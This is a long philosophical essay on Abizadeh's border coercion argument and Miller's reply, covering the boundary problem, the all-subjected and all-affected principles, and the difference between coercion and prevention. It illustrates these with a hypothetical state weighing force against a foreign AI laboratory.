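# The border coercion argument and whether a state must justify its coercion of foreigners to them

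## Who is owed a justification when a state uses force across its borders?

According to the border coercion argument, a state that keeps people out by force owes them both a justification and a share in the decision. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh argued in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008) that anyone committed to democracy at home has to accept this. David Miller, a political theorist at Oxford, replied that border controls prevent people from entering one particular country and do not coerce them. Both men were writing about immigration, but states also use force well beyond their borders, and there too one can ask whether they answer only to their own voters or also to the people they use force against.

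In a case that neither of them discusses, State A's elected government believes that a laboratory in State B is close to building an AI system that could kill or subjugate a great many people. The government could try to stop the project or set it back in four ways. It could attack the data centre where the laboratory trains its system. It could sabotage the work covertly, so that for months nobody in State B knows why the machines keep failing. It could threaten to do either unless the laboratory stops. Or it could cut off the specialised chips that the project needs, which involves no violence in State B.

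Suppose the government won its election fairly and most of its voters back it on this. It then has an elected mandate, the authority its own citizens give it by electing it. But the engineers in the data centre had no vote in that election, and neither did the families who live next to the building or the patients whose hospital, in a third country, keeps its records on the same machines. Nobody has asked any of these people, even though State A will also save many of them if it is right about the danger.

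### Four separate questions

Whether State A does more good than harm is a question about consequences. Answering it requires estimating the lives saved and lost, allowing for the chance that the government has misjudged the laboratory, and comparing the result with that of acting differently or doing nothing.

Whether the act is morally permissible is a separate question, because most people think some acts are wrong even when they do more good than harm. A surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with his organs. State A could perhaps stop the project by kidnapping the engineers' children, but few people would call that permissible, however many lives it saved.

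Legality is a separate question that depends on treaties and custom, chiefly the United Nations Charter's general ban on force between states and the exceptions to it. A lawyer can answer it without deciding whether the law is good. A ban on chip exports may well be lawful where an air strike is not, even if both do the same damage to the project.

Democratic legitimacy is the standing a law or a use of power has because those subject to it could take part in making it as free equals. Abizadeh gives the example of an enlightened autocrat, whose laws may be perfectly just but lack democratic legitimacy because they are only his edicts. Conversely, a vote that includes everyone with a right to take part can still have a monstrous result.

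In ordinary speech, "legitimate" can mean lawful or simply acceptable, and philosophers disagree about its meaning too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* entry describes a dispute between those who judge a decision's legitimacy mainly by the procedure behind it and those who judge it at least partly by the values it serves. Abizadeh's account of democratic legitimacy relies heavily on procedure, though he requires that the procedure treat people as free and equal.

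Defending State A by pointing to the millions it will save addresses the balance of good and harm, and perhaps permissibility, but not democratic legitimacy. Even if the act lacks democratic legitimacy, it doesn't follow that State A must refrain. The philosopher Vuko Andrić (2020) makes this point in *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?* about laws that claim to bind people all over the world. He argues that such laws conflict with the ideal of democracy if the people they bind have no say, but that other ideals might justify them despite this democratic shortcoming.

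### Hypothetical and actual justification

The claim that State A must "justify" its act to people in State B can mean two different things, as a domestic quarrel illustrates.

Four people rent a flat. Ana, who holds the deposit, writes a cleaning rota and sets a ten-pound fine for anyone who skips a turn. The rota divides the work equally and allows for Ben's night shifts, and each of the four would have reason to accept it if they thought it over fairly. Ana therefore has a hypothetical justification, meaning reasons that people could accept as free equals, whether or not anyone asks them. She then tapes the rota to the fridge and starts collecting fines.

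Ben objects that Ana made the rota alone and will presumably make the next one alone too, though he doesn't object to anything in it. He wants an actual justification, a real process in which the person subject to power can take part in deciding how others use it. If the four had made the same rota together, he would have no complaint.

Abizadeh distinguishes liberalism from democratic theory by the kind of justification each requires. Liberalism, as he construes it, requires hypothetical justification. Whoever holds power must be able to defend its use with reasons that take account of each person's interests and status as a free equal. This restricts what counts as a good reason but leaves open who must take part in the decision. Democratic theory requires actual justification, which means that those under the power must have the opportunity to take part in the political processes that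 determine its use, on terms consistent with their freedom and equality.

The condition about terms rules out some cases in which a person does take part. If the other three outvote Ben every week and never give him a reason, he has taken part, but hardly as an equal. Abizadeh likewise denies that simple majority voting is enough where an entrenched majority can impose its laws on an entrenched minority without giving reasons. He deliberately leaves other points open, such as whether people must take part in person or can do so through representatives, and invites readers to fill in whichever theory of democracy they prefer.

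State A may well have a hypothetical justification for people in State B, since the AI system could kill them too. That justification may be strong, depending on how good the evidence is. But thinking hard and honestly about their interests is not an actual justification, and neither is publishing the reasons after the data centre has burned down. If the sabotage is covert, State A cannot give its reasons in advance without spoiling the operation. The dispute is over whether it owes these people anything more than good reasons.

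### The demos and the boundary problem

An actual justification needs participants, so someone has to specify who they are. The demos is the group of people entitled to take part in a democratic decision. In practice, it is mostly the people living within a state's borders. The opening chapter of the collection edited by Fung and Gray (2024), in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination*, lists the exceptions: children, visitors and most resident foreigners cannot vote in the country where they are, while citizens living abroad can usually vote in the country they left.

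Definitions of democracy are little help in deciding who should have a vote. The economist Joseph Schumpeter defined democracy as an arrangement in which individuals gain the power to decide by competing for the people's vote. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius points out in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* that this definition does not specify who the people are. State A is a democracy under Schumpeter's definition, but the definition leaves open whether anyone in State B should have a vote there.

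The political theorist Frederick Whelan called this the boundary problem in an essay of 1983. Robert Dahl, who had complained in 1970 that the great philosophers of democracy almost totally neglected it, returned to it at length in 1989. It is the question of who belongs to the demos, and a vote cannot settle it. To see why, suppose that State A decides to be scrupulous:

1. It calls a referendum on whether to disable the project. Before anyone can vote, somebody must decide whether people in State B may take part.
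2. State A therefore calls a preliminary referendum on whether they may take part. That referendum needs a list of voters as well, so somebody must decide whether people in State B belong on it.
3. A further referendum could settle that list, but it would need a list of its own, and so on without end.

At some point, a list of voters has to be decided by some means other than a vote. Miller (2020) writes in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* that a democracy with boundaries apparently cannot be "democratic all the way down".

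People have seriously disputed who should get a vote. The Good Friday Agreement on Northern Ireland went to referendums in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland, while the UK government spoke for the citizens of Great Britain. Arrhenius observes that an old-style Unionist would have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or perhaps of Northern Ireland alone, while an Irish nationalist would have dismissed either electorate as a kind of gerrymander. Both could be sincere democrats who wanted the matter put to a vote. Similarly, when Stockholm held a local referendum on charging drivers to enter the city, only city residents could vote, and many people thought suburban commuters should have been included.

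Whelan concluded that democracy, as a method by which a group makes decisions, cannot also create the group, and that its admirers should claim somewhat less for it. Dahl also thought that democratic ideas give no definitive answer to the question of who belongs in the group. Arrhenius is less pessimistic but agrees that the problem is fundamental, because a decision made by the wrong group is not democratic even if the method is. Miller describes two responses from people who give up on a solution. Some accept the existing states because any new boundary would also be arbitrary, a position that would suit the citizens of State A better than the alternative. Others treat every boundary as permanently open to challenge from the people it excludes.

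Miller thinks that asking only who votes is too narrow. He distinguishes the constituency (the people who may take part in a decision), the domain (the places and people the decision applies to) and the scope (the range of issues the body may decide). Ideally the three line up, and a body of people decides matters that are properly its own for an area that only it inhabits. In State A's case they do not line up, because the constituency is State A's electorate and the explosion is in State B. On Miller's scheme, one could correct this either by bringing people in State B into the decision, at least in principle, or by having State A decide less about what happens there.

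### The all-subjected and all-affected principles

The all-subjected principle might settle who should have a vote if voting cannot. It holds that everyone subject to a political decision should have a say in it, but its supporters disagree about what "subject" means. Andrić distinguishes a version that gives a say to the people whom a decision legally binds from one that gives it to the people whom it exposes to coercion by the state. A person can meet one condition without meeting the other. If State A passed a statute forbidding dangerous AI research anywhere, the statute would purport to bind an engineer in State B even if no official of State A could ever reach her. A missile fired by State A would expose her to force without imposing any legal duty on her.

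The all-affected principle is wider, and gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. Dahl gave well-known early statements of both principles, the wider one in 1970 and the narrower one in 1989.

The two principles often agree. Miller notes that both condemned parliaments elected only by men making laws for women, since those laws deeply affected women and also bound them. The principles would also agree about a country sealed off from the rest of the world, and the chapter in Fung and Gray's collection suggests Japan as an example, just before the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived in the 1850s. If nothing Japan did reached anyone outside it, the people affected by its decisions and the people governed by its laws were all in Japan.

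The all-affected and all-subjected principles give different results for pollution that crosses borders. Suppose that State A licenses a coal-fired power station and the wind carries the smoke into State B, where people breathe it and some fall ill. Under the all-affected principle, these people should have a say in the licence, but under the all-subjected principle they should not, because State A has neither given them orders nor used force against them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on democracy uses cross-border pollution as an example of people being affected by a decision without being subjected to it.

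War is harder to classify. According to the chapter in Fung and Gray's collection, the all-affected principle would give a say to the people a state's wars directly affect, among others. Whether those people are also subject to that state depends on what subjection means. This matters a great deal for State A because Abizadeh argues from the coercion version of the narrower, subjection-based principle. He does not reject the all-affected principle, but leaves it aside because he thinks he can reach his conclusion without it.

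Abizadeh's conclusion concerned immigration, and neither he nor Miller applied their dispute to AI, so what follows for State A extends their reasoning in a way either might reject. But if the argument is sound, it applies beyond immigration, because its premise is about whom a state coerces, whatever the coercion is over. In a note, Abizadeh extends it to laws that claim jurisdiction over people abroad, such as the American Helms-Burton Act of 1996, which threatened foreign companies that traded with Cuba.

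## How does Abizadeh argue that foreigners are owed a say over borders?

When Abizadeh wrote, people often defended closed borders on democratic grounds. Liberals such as Joseph Carens had argued that people should be free to move between countries, and many replied that a self-governing people must be able to decide whom it lets in. Even Phillip Cole, a liberal critic of immigration controls, accepted this view of democracy and proposed to put some matters beyond any people's democratic powers. Abizadeh thinks both sides misdescribe democracy. He does not defend democracy and asks only what follows for someone who already believes in it, so his argument has no force for a reader who would accept rule by a wise autocrat.

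He calls his argument "surprisingly simple" and states it in two premises. They depend, though, on an account of autonomy that he gives beforehand and on an assumption that he brings into the open afterwards. With everything included, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person is autonomous only if she has the mental capacities to form and pursue projects of her own, has an adequate range of valuable options, and is independent, meaning that nobody subjects her to their will by coercion or manipulation.
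2. Coercion always invades a person's independence, whatever it does to her capacities and options.
3. Whoever coerces a person must therefore either stop or justify the coercion in a way consistent with her autonomy.
4. For a democrat, this means that a state owes an actual justification to everyone over whom it exercises coercive power.
5. "Everyone" here means all persons and not just all citizens, because the demos is in principle unbounded.
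6. A state's border controls subject foreigners as well as citizens to coercion.
7. A state therefore owes an actual justification for its border controls to foreigners as well as citizens.

In a later paper, *The Democratic Legitimacy of Border Coercion*, Abizadeh calls this conclusion the democratic borders thesis.

### Coercion and autonomy

Abizadeh begins with autonomy because he doubts that freedom matters for its own sake. A red light and a ban on someone's religion both restrict her freedom, but only the ban is serious. He therefore thinks freedoms matter for the sake of autonomy, which the legal philosopher Joseph Raz describes as a life in which a person has some control over her destiny and isn't simply at somebody else's disposal.

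Coercion can damage each of Raz's three conditions. Years of solitary confinement may destroy a prisoner's capacity to plan. Coercion also removes options, although this need not matter much, because Raz requires only an adequate range of good options, not the largest possible number or any particular one. Coercion can violate independence even when many options remain, because it subjects one person to another's will. A soldier who blocks a road imposes his will on a traveller even if six other roads are open, whereas a landslide that blocks it only removes an option.

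Abizadeh uses the example of a slave whose enlightened master gives her plenty of good options. She is content to stay, but he would beat her if she tried to leave. Abizadeh counts her as subject to coercion because exposure to the threat is enough, whether or not it changes what she does.

Pellegrino (2018), in *The circumstances and context of bounded democracy. Some qualms*, gives another example of the same thought. A benevolent scientist, Jack, sets up a device that sends impulses to a man's brain and makes him want an ice cream. Jack can't predict when the man would have wanted one anyway, so he also runs the device on days when it makes no difference to what the man does. Pellegrino thinks the man is unfree even then, because Jack's will is among the causes of his action. Pellegrino uses the case to argue against the view that a society in which everyone agreed would not need democracy.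 He thinks its members could still object to a ruler who decided for them.

Abizadeh's argument relies heavily on the claim that coercion always invades independence. Miller begins his reply by disputing this claim, denying that blocking one option while leaving enough others is coercion at all. But even if Abizadeh is right, invading someone's independence isn't necessarily wrong. Most people would be worse off if nobody could lock up thieves, and schools and hospitals depend on taxes that people pay partly under threat. Abizadeh therefore adopts from the philosopher Michael Blake what he calls the autonomy principle, which requires a state either to give up a coercive practice or to justify it consistently with the ideal of autonomy. One way to justify coercive institutions is to show that they add more to people's autonomy overall than they take away, but the gain has to go to the same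 people who are coerced. A tax that pays for a citizen's schooling may pass this test, but it is harder to see how a border fence could pass it for the person it keeps out.

Liberals and democrats can both accept the autonomy principle and still disagree, as Ana and Ben did, over whether good reasons are enough to justify coercion. Abizadeh mentions two ways a democrat might argue from autonomy to a share in the decision. One is that people without a say have no reliable protection against whoever coerces them. The other is that a person can be autonomous under coercive laws only if she can see herself as one of their authors.

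Abizadeh doesn't choose between actual and hypothetical justification, and James objects in *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* that he notes the difference but never argues for the actual kind. Abizadeh could answer that he is writing for people who have already made that choice. But most democrats probably made it with lifelong residents in mind, who live under all of a state's laws. It isn't obvious that their choice extends to someone who is subject to one of those laws once, at an airport.

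Abizadeh calls it an obvious empirical fact that border controls coerce foreigners too. This is surely obvious for people at the border, whom states keep out with police dogs, electric wire, helicopters and prison cells. But he means all foreigners, including a Zambian who has never thought of moving to the United States. That broader claim is much less obvious, and he relies on a definition of coercion in an appendix to support it.

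### The unbounded demos

A defender of closed borders can accept nearly all of this but argue that the "everyone" to whom a democracy must justify its coercion includes only members of the people, or demos. Abizadeh agrees that this is the controversial point. He calls his own position the unbounded demos thesis, and he defends it by arguing that the opposite view, that a demos must by its nature leave some people out, is incoherent.

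Abizadeh relies partly on the boundary problem. Democrats who believe in a bounded people hold that power is legitimate only if it expresses the people's will. They also have to hold that the boundary around the people is legitimate, even though the people could not have drawn it by vote. Abizadeh thinks these two views are inconsistent.

He also relies on what he calls the externality problem. Suppose an oracle gave State A a list of its citizens, so that nobody had to vote on who belonged. The people left off the list would still have a complaint, because the list determines their status too, and State A would treat their views as ones it may ignore. Whoever draws a line between members and nonmembers exercises power over both groups but denies nonmembers a say. Abizadeh extends this point to territorial borders insofar as states use citizenship to decide whom to keep out.

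He blames both problems on the idea that the people exists as a body with its own will before any politics. In *On the Demos and its Kin*, Abizadeh (2012) adds that a shared national culture can't determine who belongs to this body either. He argues that nationalists can't fix the limits of a culture without politics, so cultural nationalism collapses into ethnic nationalism. A democrat who gives up the idea of a prior people no longer has to find one. She can say that power is legitimate insofar as those subject to it justify it to one another as free equals, and nobody is excluded from that group in advance.

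However, showing that two beliefs conflict doesn't show which one to give up. Abizadeh gives up the bounded people, but a democrat could instead give up the idea that the people's own will must have drawn its boundary. James does this by pointing out that kings and conquerors drew the borders of modern states, and that the populations inside later won a share of power from their rulers. Political rule formed these peoples before they became democratic, so a democrat doesn't have to assume that they voted themselves into existence. James admits that this leaves democrats with borders that some rulers drew for racist or imperialist reasons.

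Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, argues that the circle is vicious only for those who regard democracy purely as a procedure. If democracy also rests on values, above all political equality, one can ask which demos would best secure them. Song argues that it is the population of a territorial state. States protect equal rights and make it clear which representatives answer to whom, and she thinks their members are more likely to have the solidarity people need to listen to each other and share wealth. Nili (2017), in *Democratic Theory, the Boundary Problem, and Global Reform*, regards the whole problem as a distraction. John Rawls took it as given that a government must treat its citizens with equal respect, and Nili doubts that anyone would call Rawls's theory incomplete for not deriving this from the theory itself.

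So the boundary problem proves less than Abizadeh needs. It shows that a fixed demos must be justified by something other than its own votes, but if it can be, it may stay fixed. And even if a demos doesn't have to exclude anyone, it doesn't follow that it includes everyone, just as a village choir that doesn't have to turn anyone away need not include the whole village.

The externality problem concerns foreigners more directly, because it is a complaint on behalf of the people outside the boundary. But it shows incoherence only in the views of someone who already accepts that a state must justify its power to everyone subjected to it, which someone who thinks a democracy answers only to its members does not. Abizadeh's best reply comes from the history of the vote. A state that excluded women could have said that women weren't part of the people, and democrats rightly refused to let it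 settle the matter by definition. He thinks the same principle applies to foreigners.

I find the comparison persuasive up to a point.

A fair-minded defender of closed borders might agree that "you aren't a member" is no answer when membership is what is in dispute. But she could oppose the exclusion of women because they lived under the whole of the law for their whole lives, and she need not conclude from this that a would-be visitor has the same claim.

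Abizadeh could defend a more modest thesis than the claim that everyone in the world belongs to a single demos. He needs to show only that a person's lack of citizenship doesn't by itself cancel what a state owes her when it coerces her. Defenders of closed borders would then have to explain why citizens alone are entitled to decide. Song and James both try to explain this, so the modest thesis shifts the burden of proof but doesn't settle the dispute.

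The externality problem matters less for State A than at a border, because bombing a data centre doesn't sort people into members and nonmembers. Extending Abizadeh's reasoning to the engineers inside requires his broader claim that a state must justify its coercion to everyone it coerces, whether or not a border is involved.

### Walzer's objection

The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that control over admission belongs to the deepest meaning of self-determination. Without it, he thought, there could be no "communities of character", peoples with a distinctive way of life. If a country votes for high taxes and free health care but lets anyone move there, so many patients might arrive that the service collapses. The citizens would lose something they had chosen together, and each would have less control over her own life. The objection therefore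 rests on autonomy, as Abizadeh's argument does.

Abizadeh replies that Walzer assumes the citizens alone are the "self" in self-determination, which is the point in dispute. This reply depends on the unbounded demos thesis, but he has another that doesn't. He says a reason for having a border need not be a reason for one side to control it alone. Ontario and Manitoba, for example, have a border between them, but people cross it freely and the two provinces settle the rules jointly through federal institutions. Abizadeh asks whether each of the five reasons for having borders that he finds most plausible also supports a unilateral right to close them.

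One defence of borders is that they protect diversity. People can choose between ways of life only if different ways of life exist, and some of these need the support of political institutions. Nobody could choose between a libertarian society and an egalitarian one if a single world government imposed the same system everywhere. But if the egalitarian country closes its border, it adds nothing to a foreigner's options. Abizadeh concludes that it is self-defeating to defend borders for the sake of diversity and then let each country close them. He adds that few people expect the open border between France and Germany to turn the French into Germans.

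One of his readers objected that a country might have the right to close its border but never use that right. Abizadeh answers that foreigners would then depend on the citizens' goodwill, which isn't enough for a democrat. Ben had the same complaint about the rota, which was fair but which Ana alone could change.

Still, Abizadeh draws too strong a conclusion from the argument from diversity. By his own account, autonomy requires an adequate range of options but no particular option. If one country closes its border, most foreigners will still have an adequate range. They are likely to lose it only if many other countries do the same or if they have very few options at home. The argument therefore counts against a world of closed countries, but it doesn't show that every foreigner is owed a say over each country's border.

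He thinks three of the other reasons also count against unilateral closure. Separate states guard against world tyranny, but people who flee a tyrant need another state to let them in. Small political units give each citizen more influence, but who may live in which unit concerns people on both sides of the border. Borders also let people share a state with those they want to live with. In Abizadeh's example, five groups of equal size live in a world of two states. A and B want to live with each other and nobody else, and so do D and E, while C wants to join D and E. If D and E can refuse, C has to live with A and B, and only D and E get their wish. If they can't refuse, A, B and C get theirs, which makes three groups instead of two. Abizadeh compares C to the Jewish refugees aboard the *St. Louis*, whom Cuba and the United States turned away and who had to return to Europe.

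The count settles the matter only if the aim is to satisfy as many people as possible. D and E may say that they have a right to choose whom they live with, no matter how many others would prefer a different arrangement. Wellman (2011), in *The Democratic Case for Open Borders*, appeals to freedom of association. According to Nili, Wellman thinks this freedom almost always outweighs the claims of would-be immigrants, even desperate ones. Nili points out that it is far from obvious why it should matter so much.

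Minority protection is the one reason for drawing borders that Abizadeh finds compatible with unilateral control over them. Imagine 200,000 people who speak their own language in a state of 50 million. They lose every vote on schools and broadcasting, and the state can't be neutral about language because it has to operate in some language. If they have their own state, they can live under laws they recognise as theirs. But if 300,000 speakers of the majority language then move in, the original inhabitants will be a minority again. Protecting them is therefore a reason to let them close the border as well as a reason to draw it. Abizadeh accepts that democratic legitimacy might require giving them some power to close it, since otherwise they may be unable to take part in politics as equals.

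He limits this exception to very specific conditions, and a country of 50 million could hardly use it to turn away a few thousand refugees. But the unbounded demos thesis makes the exception harder to limit. If the demos is in principle the whole world, every nation is a minority in it, even India, with less than a fifth of the world's people. Abizadeh can reply that he means minorities that newcomers would otherwise dominate. But citizens and foreigners are likely to disagree about when newcomers would dominate, and he gives no rule for deciding between them.

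### How large a say

Abizadeh requires only that citizens and foreigners control the border jointly, or that institutions in which both take part give control to the citizens. He doesn't conclude that borders should be open, because foreigners could take part in the decision and lose, which could result in a strict immigration policy.

Abizadeh agrees that people with more at stake should have more say, but he denies that citizens always have far more at stake than foreigners. His counterexample is the Africans who risk their lives in the waters between Morocco and Spain. He measures stakes by Raz's second condition, an adequate range of valuable options. At Spain's border, for example, everyone subject to the controls would get some say, because the controls invade everyone's independence. A Canadian who is happy in Toronto and has no use for Spain would have the least say. A Moroccan nurse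 with a good job at home and a better one waiting in Málaga would have more, and a man who can't make a decent life where he is would have still more. Spanish citizens would perhaps have the most.

One reader suspected Abizadeh of implicitly relying on the all-affected principle. He answers that a person's stakes help determine how much say she gets once she is subject to coercion, but not whether she gets one. The distinction is sound, but it excludes no foreigner from a say over borders, since he holds that border controls coerce every foreigner. It would matter more in a case like State A's, where a government might coerce some foreigners and merely affect others.

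The weighting also brings back a version of the boundary problem. Somebody has to judge how valuable the option of living in Spain is to the nurse, and Abizadeh says nobody can legitimately do this without her participation. She therefore needs a say before anyone has worked out how large it should be. Song argues that even if people end up with different rights of participation, everyone subject to the coercion seems to need an equal right to help decide what those rights are. For border controls, that would give everyone in the world an equal say in that decision.

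Abizadeh rejects simple majority rule both within states and for the world's population as a whole, and expects people to work out the institutions by trial and error. He admits that no global demos exists, and treats the idea as a standard for criticising existing states, not a blueprint. He thinks the best institutions and actions depend on historical circumstances. By that standard, he says, today's border regimes can't get much worse, and foreigners should have a greater voice in them.

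Rodin (2025), in *Does Democratic Legitimacy Have a Boundary Problem?*, finds this too open-ended. He argues that a democracy must be able to make a decision without first debating who should make it. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought that a legitimate state must be able to justify its power to its subjects in terms that make sense to them. Rodin takes those subjects to be the state's citizens. Foreigners may still have a complaint, but he classes it as one about justice.

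This would be a strong reply to someone who wanted every decision to wait for a global demos, but Abizadeh can accept that a state will make decisions before one exists and still say that they fall short of full democratic legitimacy. In a passage that Rodin quotes, Williams counted as a state's subject anyone under its power whom it considers itself entitled to coerce by law, not only its citizens. That seems to include a foreigner in a cell at the border. Williams noticed that a state might claim too many people as subjects, but he chose not to pursue the question.

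James worries that Abizadeh's argument condemns all borders alike. Côte d'Ivoire would owe a say to French people looking for cheap beach houses, just as a rich country would owe one to people fleeing poverty. The weighting makes some difference, because the French house-hunters would be entitled to a much smaller say and so lose less when they have none. But they would still be entitled to one, so Abizadeh has to accept that a poor country also lacks democratic legitimacy when it turns them away on its own authority.

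## Is preventing someone from doing one thing coercion?

Abizadeh thinks border controls coerce every foreigner, including a woman in Lusaka who has never thought of moving to the United States, even though no American official has touched her or changed anything she does. In the appendix to his 2008 paper, he explains how this is possible by distinguishing between actually coercing a person and subjecting her to coercion. A state actually coerces her only if it helps to stop her from doing something she would otherwise probably have done. It subjects her to coercion if it uses, authorises or threatens force against her, even if this makes no difference to what she does. A prisoner who breaks the locks and beats back the guards has still been subjected to coercion, and so has one who has no wish to leave. Abizadeh holds that subjecting someone to coercion is enough to create a duty to justify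 it to her.

### Acts, threats and authorised force

On this account, a coercive act must be intentional and must normally deprive a person in advance of something she could otherwise have done. Not every such act is coercive, but Abizadeh thinks that using physical force in this way always is. For him, force includes pushing a person around and restricting the space in which her body can move, so a wall counts. Authorising officials to use force also counts, provided they are able to use it.

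A coercive threat depends on what the person believes. Abizadeh adapts his account of threats from the philosophers Robert Nozick and Joseph Raz, and gives six conditions for P to coerce Q by threatening her:

1. P tells Q that he intends to bring about outcome X if she does A.
2. Q believes that doing A and suffering X would be worse for her than avoiding both, so X gives her a reason not to do A.
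3. P makes the threat because he believes that X gives her this reason.
4. Q believes that P can bring about X and intends to do so if she does A.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Part of her reason for not doing A is to avoid X.

A threat must meet the first four conditions to subject Q to coercion, and all six to coerce her. Suppose a state threatens to imprison anyone who speaks in public. If a woman keeps quiet for fear of prison, the threat meets all six conditions. If she speaks anyway, it fails the fifth, and if she never wanted to speak, it fails the sixth, but in both cases the state has still subjected her to coercion.

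Many harmless threats also meet the first four conditions. A man hardly coerces his sister by telling her that he'll stop lending her his car if she smokes in it. Abizadeh therefore adds a normative condition, N, that the threat must invade Q's autonomy. He then proposes condition S, that X must involve physical force against Q, and holds that a threat is coercive if it meets N and S along with the first four. In a note, he says he would also defend two alternatives to S. One is that X would leave Q without an adequate range of valuable options. The other is that X would remove an option fundamental to her life plans, as when someone threatens to end a pianist's career.

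He sets out the logic formally. Let *o* mean that a threat meets conditions 1 to 4, *r* that it threatens physical force against Q, *p* that it subjects her to coercion, and *q* that it invades her autonomy. Then:

- N: *p* → *q*
- S: (*r* and *o*) → *p*
- Therefore: (*r* and *o*) → *q*

The inference is valid, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts the conclusion. If a threat must invade autonomy to count as coercive, one must first show that threats of force do invade it. When Miller pressed this point, Abizadeh (2010) admitted in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* that his original wording had been misleading and that the link needs its own argument. He argues that whoever threatens force against a person threatens to use her body for purposes that aren't hers. His dispute with Miller depends entirely on whether this argument is good.

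### Four groups of foreigners

Abizadeh applies the definitions to four groups of Mexicans and Zambians. American agents physically stop some at the border, which is a coercive act. Others stay away because they fear American penalties, and their cases meet all six conditions for a threat. The cases of those who cross illegally meet only the first four conditions, and the cases of those who never meant to come meet the first five. Abizadeh concludes that the United States subjects all four groups to coercion but actually coerces only those it stops or deters.

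Some people who never meant to come probably don't meet even the first four conditions. Someone who has never heard of American immigration law doesn't believe that the United States will do anything to her, so a threat has no effect on her. But Abizadeh has another way to include her, because American officers have the authority and the means to stop her by force if she arrives, whether or not she knows it.

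Abizadeh makes this explicit in 2010. Imagine that border officers have a secret list of people to turn back, and that a Zambian engineer is on it. Nobody has threatened her, and she may still believe that she could visit Chicago, but the officers are ready to stop her. Abizadeh calls this "invigilation", a term he takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, and says that a secret directive subjects a person to it just as much as a published law does. This seems right, since keeping the list secret doesn't give her the option of visiting Chicago. If anything, she is worse off for not knowing, because she may buy a ticket and then be turned back.

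One of Abizadeh's readers worried that these definitions include too many people. Nigeria imprisons men for having sex with men, and the definitions might imply that it thereby coerces a gay American who has no interest in going there. Abizadeh says it doesn't, because Nigeria doesn't threaten to punish him for what he does in Ohio. A threat against him would have to combine two acts that different laws govern, entering Nigeria and having sex there. Border laws are unusual, he says, because they always address outsiders as well as insiders. This answer is good on threats but weaker on authorised force. Nigerian police stand ready to arrest the American if he goes to Lagos and breaks the law, much as American officers stand ready to stop the engineer if she flies to Chicago.

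### Miller's distinction

Miller (2010) replied in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* that Abizadeh had confused coercion with prevention. He accepted that border controls may restrict foreigners' freedom, but denied that they entitle foreigners to a democratic say.

Nguyen (2014), in *The Debate of Immigration*, sets out Miller's definitions of coercion and prevention, with examples. P coerces Q if he forces her into a fairly specific course of action by threatening bad consequences if she refuses. A mugger does this when he demands all of a woman's cash at knifepoint. P merely prevents Q from acting if he closes one course of action and leaves her others. Miller thinks prevention also needs a justification, because it makes people less free. But it need not damage their autonomy if they still have enough good options, so the person prevented doesn't necessarily have a right to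 take part in the decision. He accepts that prevention gets closer to coercion the more options it closes.

Miller also accepts that states coerce migrants when they handcuff them and put them on planes. To separate this from border control itself, he imagines a state that surrounds its territory with a barrier nobody can cross without permission. He thinks this state prevents people who arrive at the barrier from entering one country but does not coerce them into doing anything.

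A blog post on the exchange, *Coercion, Prevention and the Nature of Autonomy* (2010), compares this to refusing a marriage proposal, since the rejected suitor can still marry someone else. The comparison makes Miller's view sound natural, but only because everyone agrees that people may refuse a marriage proposal. Miller and Abizadeh disagree about whether citizens alone may refuse entry to a country.

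Miller and Abizadeh both accept Raz's three conditions of autonomy, and both think that a threat invades autonomy if it leaves someone without an adequate range of options. According to Abizadeh, Miller also accepts that prevention requires democratic justification when it has this effect. This is a considerable concession, because many people who try to cross borders have very few good options at home. Miller could reply that one closed border rarely leaves anyone without adequate options, since there are other countries to try. The dispute is then mainly about people who would have adequate options even if the border were closed to them, and whether a state can violate their independence by forcibly closing it.

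### Jane and the Thai restaurant

Miller thinks that preventing someone from doing one thing can't be coercion, and gives an example. Peter wants to eat with Jane and suggests a Thai restaurant. Jane says that she won't come if he goes there but will gladly join him anywhere else. She is trying to deter him from one option by making it less attractive, but nobody would say that Peter has lost his independence.

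Abizadeh agrees about Peter, and he never claimed that people lose their independence whenever someone else rules out a course of action. But states, unlike Jane, threaten force. He therefore changes the example so that Jane credibly threatens to kill Peter or lock him up if he goes to the Thai restaurant. Peter can still eat anywhere else, so by Miller's definition she is only preventing him from going there, but Abizadeh thinks she is obviously coercing him.

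This is the best argument on either side. Jane closes the same option in both versions and leaves Peter the same alternatives, so their number and quality can't explain why one threat is innocent and the other outrageous. Miller claims to be using coercion in its common and familiar sense, and in that sense a man who stays away from a restaurant under threat of death has been coerced. That makes it hard for Miller to reply that the death threat is a terrible wrong of some other kind.

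Bloom and Risse (2014), in *Examining hidden coercion at state borders*, reach the same conclusion from more ordinary cases. A highwayman can demand a driver's money or forbid her to take the road she had planned. Police who block one motorway exit leave drivers every other exit, but people would ordinarily call the blockade coercion too. They add that many theorists think coercion works mainly through prevention. You make someone walk down one path by closing off all the others. On this view, forcing a person to do one thing differs from preventing her from doing another only in how many paths are closed.

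Nguyen objects that moving to another country matters far more than eating Thai food. This is true, but the importance of an option doesn't help to define coercion. An employer who rejects a job applicant may change her life more than a policeman who holds her back from a kerb, yet only the policeman uses force.

### Hayek's argument and Miller's criticism of it

Abizadeh also accuses Miller of repeating a mistake made by the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek first defined coercion as threatening to harm someone in order to make him behave in a certain way. That definition seems to make nearly all criminal law coercive. But Hayek thought that people could be free under the rule of law, so he made an exception for laws that are general and impartial, carry predictable penalties, and can be avoided. Anyone can avoid the penalty for murder, for example,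 by not committing it. Taxes are different because they require people to do a particular thing and can't be avoided.

Miller makes a similar argument about what he calls hypothetical coercion, in which a person would face coercion only if she decided to do a certain thing. He thinks this doesn't damage her autonomy.

Abizadeh answers that both men confuse making a threat with carrying it out. A person who refrains from murder avoids arrest, but the state has still threatened her. All conditional threats are hypothetical in this sense, including the mugger's, since his victim can avoid the knife by handing over her cash. Ronald Hamowy, a libertarian critic of Hayek, had pointed out an odd consequence of Hayek's view. If someone threatens to kill a man for buying anything from one shopkeeper, Hayek has to say the man isn't coerced as long as he can shop elsewhere.

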